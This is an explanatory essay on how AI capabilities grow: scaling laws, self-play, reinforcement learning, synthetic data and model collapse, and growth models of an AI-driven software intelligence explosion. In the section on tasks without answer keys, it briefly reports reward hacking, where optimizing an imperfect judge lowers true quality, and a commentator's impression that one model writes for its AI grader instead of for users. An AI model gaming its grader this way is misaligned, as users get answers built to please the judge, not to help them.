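Running more copies of a model cannot correct a mistake that they all share, but a better model could. Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute, having it generate its own training data, giving it longer to think about each answer, or finding new methods.

### What more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. The average loss falls in a regular way as the developer spends more compute, C, on training:

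L(C) = E + k · C^(−a).

E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The rest follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the avoidable loss. Researchers estimate E, k and a from many smaller training runs.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law of this kind to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their results put E at 1.69 and imply that a is about 0.15 if the developer enlarges the model and its training data together. Their own model, Chinchilla, had an avoidable loss of about 0.25. To halve that, a developer would need

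2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100

times as much compute. If the first training run cost $10 million, a run that halved the avoidable loss would cost about $1 billion at the same prices, and one that halved it again would cost about $100 billion. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce the bill. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, each halving takes about two years.

Scaling laws can accurately predict the results of training runs far larger than those used to fit them. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Genewein and colleagues also consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple versions sometimes break down.

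But ability can improve unevenly even when loss falls smoothly. Suppose a calculation has 30 steps and one wrong step spoils the result. If the error rate per step halves from 20% to 10%, the chance of a correct result rises from 0.1% to 4%, which a user would hardly notice. The next four halvings raise it to 21%, 47%, 69% and 83%. The error rate falls steadily, but the ability seems to appear suddenly and then level off.

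Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind, and disappear if the test gives partial credit. Forecasters can therefore look for early progress in the partial scores, though this matters less to a customer who needs the right total.

A rare skill can also improve a lot with little change in the average loss. If one token in 10,000 depends on the skill and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5, the average drops by only 0.00045, so a developer who watched only the average could miss the improvement.

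### How fast the strongest models are improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish models, and Epoch AI finds that scores tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years. The index links old and new benchmarks through the models that have taken both. A gap of about three points on the index can correspond to a large difference in scores or almost none, depending on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one model with an ECI of 138.8 scored 8%, while another with 142.0 scored 19%.

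According to Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the time horizon is doubling about every four months.

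One later model fits the trend. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 165 for early September, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's new model that month at 166. It is less certain that reasoning caused the faster growth, because an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that growth nearly doubled from April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out.

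The ECI can't measure the gap between AI and human capability. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning arbitrary scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and no point on it marks the median person or a group of experts. Researchers could ask people to take the same benchmarks, but a single score would describe their abilities badly. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath, yet many can run a household or a shop, which the benchmarks hardly test.

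A single number does not describe the models very well either. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. One research organisation's work is a narrow sample, but it is work that one might expect these models to do well.

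### How AlphaZero taught itself

A model that learns only by predicting human text has no direct reason to do better than the people who wrote it. DeepMind's game programs learned from their own play instead. AlphaZero, published in 2018, started with random moves and the rules of the game, and improved in a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
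2. A search program uses these numbers to look ahead. It examines about 800 continuations, mostly those that begin with promising moves.
3. The program plays one of the moves that the search favoured, and continues in this way against itself until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
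5. The improved network guides the next search, and the loop starts again.

For example, suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search finds that the first move loses a piece and spends 560 of its 800 continuations on the second. Training then pushes the network's probability for the second move towards 560/800 = 70%. Next time, the network will favour that move at once, and the search can use its effort to look further ahead. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

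(z − v)² − Σ π · ln p,

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, and π and p are the shares that the search and the network give to each move.

The loop works because a search finds better moves than the network that guides it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports the difference for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in nearly the same way. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without search.

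| Program | Learned from | Results | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | Beat professionals 60–0 online and Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0 | 4,858 |
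| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training and AlphaGo Master 89–11 after forty | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Self-play only | Won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero | – |

Taken at face value, AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446 Elo points over the version that beat Lee Sedol means it would win about 4,000 games for each one it lost. AlphaZero also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, it overtook the Stockfish of the time after four hours of training, and then won 155 games and lost 6 in a match of 1,000. Training took so few hours because DeepMind used thousands of chips. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

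Even so, a program can learn only from positions that come up in its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a strong program that had also learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, partly by letting KataGo surround its stones and then surrounding KataGo's. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games. KataGo would beat almost anyone who played normally, but its large average lead did not extend to every situation.

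### From games to mathematics and code

Developers can use a similar loop wherever a computer can check the answer. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the reasoning in each attempt more or less likely in proportion to that difference. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

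The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its models, which was given no human examples of reasoning in this stage of training, improved its accuracy on a competition for strong American high-school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also became longer, without any instruction to write more. For code, a program can check the model's answer by running it against a set of tests.

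DeepMind's AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero because it searches for proofs in the formal language Lean and learns from those it finds. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and another DeepMind system solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it had not yet solved. It spent up to three days on one problem, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

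Researchers disagree about how much new ability this training creates. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue et al., 2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. Training had apparently made the models better at finding solutions that the original models could already find occasionally. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu et al., 2025) reported that longer training on more varied tasks also let a model solve problems that the original never solved. The first result may therefore reflect short training more than a limit of the method. Even if training only makes models more reliable at what they can already do, that is valuable because it lets them attempt longer tasks.

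It is much harder to use the loop where there is no answer key. A computer can't check whether an essay is good, and the result of a business strategy may take years to arrive. Developers can ask people to rate the answers, or train another model to predict those ratings, but the system may then learn to please the judge. Leo Gao and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). When they picked the best of many answers according to an imperfect judge, the true quality of the chosen answer followed

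R = d · (α − β·d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the judge. Quality rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone, although the judge's scores are still going up.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which is often not what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish the cause.

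Better judges would make self-made training data more useful in fields where answers are hard to check. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and developers can break a vague goal into parts that are easier to check, such as whether a medical answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. But an answer can pass every check and still be poor. Until developers solve this problem, self-made training data will probably widen AI's lead in mathematics and programming faster than in management or writing.

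### Running out of human text

Developers also want AI-generated data because they may run out of human-made data. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to exhaust this supply between 2026 and 2032.

Such dates come from a simple calculation. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by other models, and the stock of text is about eight times larger. If a developer enlarges the model and its data in equal proportion, using eight times the data requires 8 × 8 = 64 times the training compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4-fold a year. At that rate, the text would last about three years, since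 4³ = 64.

Models can write as much new text as developers want, but training on it can make the next model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Each generation was worse than the last. When given a prompt about church architecture, the ninth-generation model responded with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

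When each model trains on text written by its predecessor, rare information disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model writes 1,000 texts for its successor. Even if the model has learned the frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the texts mentions the disease. If none does, neither the successor nor any later model learns about it. Errors also accumulate, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts.

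Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers have no reason to throw away the original data. They compared two policies in a simple statistical model. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If it trains on the real data plus everything generated so far, the error is at most

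1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is therefore 10 times as large under the first policy and no more than 1.55 times as large under the second. The sum stays small because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Experiments with small language models, images and molecules showed the same difference. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

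*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, is less reassuring. In its analysis, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the total amount of data grows. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed only that the error stays limited, whereas a developer who wants a better model needs it to keep falling.

Neither analysis allows for the developer selecting the good data. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that even an imperfect checker could prevent collapse if it removed enough of the bad examples. AlphaZero similarly avoided collapse because the rules of the game determined who had won. Microsoft trained its model Phi-4 largely on synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o, and reported in 2024 that Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition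 mathematics. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly by training on what AI systems experience in simulations and the real world. The evidence supports this where something outside the model can correct its mistakes, but is much weaker elsewhere.

### More time to think

A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing the model, by letting it reason for longer. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 Elo points by searching ahead instead of playing its network's first choice. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far compute during play can replace training compute, using programs similar to AlphaZero that played the board game Hex. A program with ten times as much training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength.

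The gains from spending more compute on each problem diminish as the compute grows. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that its first full reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with a single attempt each, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's result to 83%, and using another program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The gains also depend on how hard the problem is for the model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that extra thinking could let a model beat one 14 times larger on problems the smaller model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped very little, and more training was a better use of the compute.

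More thinking can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models easy questions with distracting details. One question said that a person has an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability, and asked how many fruits the person has. Some models got such questions wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant details.

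The strongest models of late 2026 already think for a long time. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports Artificial Analysis's measurements of Claude Fable 5.2. At its most expensive setting, the model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest result so far. It took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, and it wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62 at the next setting down, about the same as its main rivals. The extra three points could be worth paying for in a proof or a security review, but few people would wait that long for help with an email.

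Longer thinking can also improve later models, as in AlphaZero's loop. If a model finds a correct proof after an hour, the developer can train the next model on that proof, and the new model may find similar proofs in minutes. This again requires a way to tell which answers are right.

### Methods nobody has found yet

More compute, data and thinking may not overcome some weaknesses of current systems, such as difficulty learning from experience. Epoch AI built EBR-bench, a benchmark based on a complex board game, to test whether models get better at a difficult task by attempting it. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they struggle to do so. The result dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

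Current models also need far more data than people. A child of 13 has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since a child also sees and touches things and inherits a brain shaped by evolution, while Qwen3 stores far more facts than any child knows. Still, a teenager can learn a new card game without seeing thousands of examples.

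Theory gives little reason to think that current methods learn as efficiently as possible. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal learner called AIXI, which considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives simpler ones more weight. It would make the best possible use of its data across all computable tasks. Nobody can build it, because the calculation is impossible, but engineers could come closer than they have.

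Other gaps are harder to define. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, which is a higher standard than matching the median person but leaves out other kinds of work. He thinks the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its faults are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. If the abstraction barrier is real, a system might also need new methods to form new concepts.

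Developers might close all of these gaps through many small improvements, without a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to such improvements. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), traced most of the gains they could explain to a single change, the switch from older networks to the transformer, the design behind current language models. They also found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute.

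A new method could matter more than its first results suggest if it raises the exponent of the scaling law. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 100 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.15, but would take about ten times as much with an exponent of 0.30. Such changes seem to be rare. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu compared several designs in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) and found that the better ones lowered the error at every scale but left the exponent about the same.

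Forecasters cannot extrapolate the effects of a method that does not exist yet. Extending the ECI trend for models without reasoning would have given an expected best score of about 145 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and the 21-point error is about as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Forecasts based on the current trend could be just as wrong, either too high or too low. Genewein and colleagues think that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods might equally well reach their limits by then.

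There have been too few major new AI methods to estimate their rate reliably. One has arrived about every five years, if we count the success of deep learning in image recognition in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. If such methods arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years would be 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. But three cases are also compatible with a true rate of one in ten years, which would make the chance 39%, or one in two years, which would make it 92%. The count also depends on hindsight. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate text, and it took several years and much larger models to show what else the transformer could do.

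## How AI research could feed on itself

People did nearly all the research behind the transformer and the first reasoning models. If AI systems did such research, each new method would also improve the AI systems looking for the next one. This is called recursive self-improvement, a term that covers everything from AI that helps human researchers to AI that replaces them. In a software feedback loop, AI improves only the software, including algorithms, code and training data, while the stock of chips stays the same.

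### Once round the loop

Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, and they discover how to run the same model with half the computation. The same chips can now run 20,000 researchers, who look for a way to halve the computation again. If the second halving takes twice as much work as the first, the 20,000 researchers need the same time as the 10,000 did, and progress continues at the same pace. If it takes only 1.5 times as much work, they need three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, they need 50% more time, and progress slows down.

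The company could also use a discovery to train better AI researchers instead of running more of them. Most models of the loop include only the number of researchers, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chip factories take years. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The paper notes that older technologies have also helped improve themselves, since engineers design chips with software that runs on chips. But design software does only part of an engineer's work, and the remaining work limits how much faster the whole job can go, whereas AI that did all the research would speed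 up all of it.

The number of AI researchers could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues use the method behind Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers to calculate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of about ten. This assumes that the AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI ran nothing else.

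### The growth model

Most mathematical treatments of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

In models of the loop, A is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed stock of chips can run. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each one is. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

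growth rate = δ · L^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, an effect economists call "fishing out". If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled. If β is above zero and the number of human researchers is fixed, growth keeps slowing. Jones argued that technology has nevertheless grown steadily because the number of researchers has grown.

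AI changes the model because it can supply the researchers. If AI does all the research, their number is the computing power available, C, times the efficiency of the software:

L = C · A.

Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

If C stays fixed, growth speeds up as A rises when the returns ratio, λ/β, is greater than 1, stays the same when it equals 1, and slows down when it is less than 1.

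Many papers call this ratio r, but Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt. Both exceed 1 in the same cases, but their values generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.25.

Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. A company could use it to predict how many AI researchers its chips will run, but not whether any of them will have an idea the first ones could not.

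### How much the threshold matters

When efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the last. If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take

1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … + 0.933⁹ ≈ 7.5

times as long as the first. The table gives the total time for different numbers of doublings, in multiples of the first doubling time.

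| Doublings of efficiency | λ − β = 0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (8-fold) | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 10 (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 (about a million-fold) | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 50 (about 10¹⁵-fold) | 14.5 | 50 | 432 |
| Infinitely many | 14.9 | Never | Never |

The three cases differ greatly in the long run. In the first, efficiency reaches infinity after 14.9 of the original doubling times, while in the last it grows ever more slowly. But a company that had seen only three doublings would find it hard to tell which case it was in. Those doublings would take 2.8 of the original doubling times in the first case and 3.2 in the last, and most estimates of AI progress differ by more than that.

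A loop just below the threshold, which slows down, is much more like one just above it, which speeds up, than like having no loop. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would take about 2.8 years with the loop that speeds up and 5.2 years with the one that slows down. Without a loop, if β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and ten would take almost 400 years.

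The threshold matters more if efficiency has a lot of room to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 powers of ten, or about 20 to 53 doublings, after AI has automated AI research. At the upper end of that range, a small difference in λ − β could determine whether the improvement takes a few years or more than a century.

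### Ideas getting harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave the best-known evidence for fishing out in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine needed more and more research effort to keep progressing at the same rate. Doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

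Such figures can give a rough returns ratio. If effort and output both grow at steady rates, the ratio is the number of times output has doubled divided by the number of times effort has doubled. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times and research effort about 4.2 times, so the ratio is about 5. The ratio was far above 1 even though chip research became much harder.

For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures give a ratio of only about 0.32, so doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%. A replication in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives 0.25. Part of the difference between chips and the economy is due to units, since doubling chip density is worth far less to the economy than doubling its productivity. The model of the software loop assumes that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers,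 so the threshold may be wrong for a returns ratio measured in other units.

Chan and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. In a software feedback loop, only the number of researchers grows, so the relevant ratio is lower than one that counts growth in every input.

The essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* questions what the evidence implies for a whole economy. Ideas may get harder to find within each product, but entrepreneurs can replace a product that has become hard to improve with a new one that is easier to improve. AI researchers might similarly leave an exhausted method for a new one. This would help only if they could keep finding new methods, and major ones have so far been rare.

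### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers have estimated the ratio for several kinds of software. The table also includes the American economy for comparison.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Returns ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Research spending | 0.32 | – |
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Language models | Published papers | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
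| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – |

Epoch AI has its best data for the chess program Stockfish. Volunteers test each proposed change in games to see how many Elo points it adds. Epoch AI converted each gain into an equivalent amount of extra computing, using the known relation between Elo and computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests. The resulting ratio of 0.83 is slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data do not rule out a ratio above it. Computing time while the program runs is also close to the quantity the model requires, but improving a chess program may be very different from improving a general AI system.

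Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software, including image recognition and programs that solve logic problems. For each kind, it started with a broad range of possible ratios and updated that range with the single data point. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result and concludes that the evidence for a software-only explosion is not strong.

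*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied a similar method to three fields of AI, measuring effort by published papers. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals for the other two fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning, both include 1. One runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71.

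They also tried a second method for language models, based on the growth of OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models rose about 3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute two thirds of the weight in research effort, because roughly two thirds of research spending goes on compute. In natural logarithms, the ratio is then

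1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Whether the field is above the threshold therefore depends on how one measures effort. If experiments need that much compute, the loop would also be much weaker than either figure suggests, because AI can supply more researchers but not more chips.

Both measures of effort leave out some of the work that contributed. Counting papers about language misses the work on computer vision that inspired "residual connections", a technique language models use. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the ratio.

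Other errors may push the estimates up. Chan and colleagues note that developers improved their algorithms while compute was growing very quickly, and that some improvements, including the transformer, bring large gains only with a lot of compute. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from having more compute, and the ratio could be lower if the stock of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio.

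Another difficulty is that the estimates for AI mostly measure training efficiency, whereas the ratio should count doublings in the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Under the weaker relation that MacAskill and Moorhouse derive for language models, a 100-fold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability only tenfold. That would halve the ratio, lowering Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold of 1. A developer could instead use the gain to train more capable AI researchers, which might be worth more than a larger number of ordinary ones. Whether the ratio exceeds 1 may therefore depend on how much more a better researcher discovers, which none of these estimates measures.

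Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the strength of the loop, arguing in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Their claim that this is possible is reasonable, but it relies on much of the same thin evidence, including Epoch AI's estimates.

### From a ratio to a speed

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. The averages for the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace. After 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, the growth rate would be ten times as high, and progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

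However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, whereas researchers duplicating each other's work would make the gain less than double. Changing λ while keeping the same returns ratio changes the result a lot.

| λ | β | Returns ratio | Time until growth is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
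| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 44 months |

The returns ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. Chan and colleagues say the ratio must eventually fall below 1 because software can only become so efficient. If λ − β started at 0.39 and fell steadily to zero over ten doublings, the growth rate would peak at about four times its original level.

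Chan and colleagues assume that automated research starts at the current pace, which leaves out the sudden increase in the number of researchers. If a company replaced 5,000 human researchers with 20 million AI researchers of the same ability, the model with λ = 1 predicts that progress would immediately become 4,000 times faster. Algorithms that now become three times more efficient in a year would do so in a little over two hours, which is less time than many experiments would take. Ho and Whitfill therefore warn against applying an equation developed for inputs that grow a few per cent a year to inputs that grow a thousandfold. They mention an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell that limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can help, but it is harder to estimate from data.

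A feedback loop too weak to accelerate on its own can still amplify other sources of growth. If the stock of chips grows steadily and the returns ratio r is below 1, software efficiency eventually grows at r/(1 − r) times the rate of the chips. With Stockfish's ratio of 0.83, software efficiency would grow about 4.9 times as fast as the stock of chips. With the American economy's ratio of 0.32, it would grow about half as fast as the stock of chips.

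In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a wider network of such effects. Better technology in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In a simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks do not change this result if automation advances quickly enough. The simulation doesn't measure the software returns ratio, but it makes the ratio less decisive, because explosive growth would not have to come from the software loop alone.

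Trammell and Korinek give research a smaller role in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They think fully automating production would greatly raise economic growth, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. But they study the whole economy, and AI ability could grow quickly for some time before economic output did.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

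In the standard model, growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity in a finite time. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote, and mathematicians call that point a singularity. Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time.

With λ − β = 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. But suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Growth again accelerates without limit, but the sum

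1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

has no upper bound. A thousand doublings take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4, and efficiency is never infinite. This is roughly what happens if dA/dt is proportional to A · log A. Ord suggests that such a case could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, because each can use the others' discoveries.

He regards this as a narrow possibility if progress is continuous. But AI systems improve in steps, which makes it much more likely. The generation time is how long one round of the loop takes, from one improvement to the next one built on it.

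For example, suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after one year. If the gains arrive only once a year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of years, because it has grown in only finitely many steps, however much each step adds.

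Ord's singularity theorem states exactly when A can reach infinity in a finite time. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the generation times, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on are the gains from each round, both of the following must be true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite, so that A has no upper limit.

Whether A reaches infinity depends more on how quickly generation times shrink than on how much A gains in each round. If the nth round takes 1/n years, A never reaches infinity, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n² years, all the rounds together take about 1.64 years, and A reaches infinity in that time even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

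Generation time is also different from doubling time. If each round of improvement takes three months and multiplies ability by 16, ability doubles about every three weeks, but it still takes three months to produce an improvement that the next round can build on. If the gains from each round keep growing, doubling time can shrink towards zero while generation time stays the same.

### Solomonoff's chips and a floor on generation time

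The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of shrinking generation times in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research that produces the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

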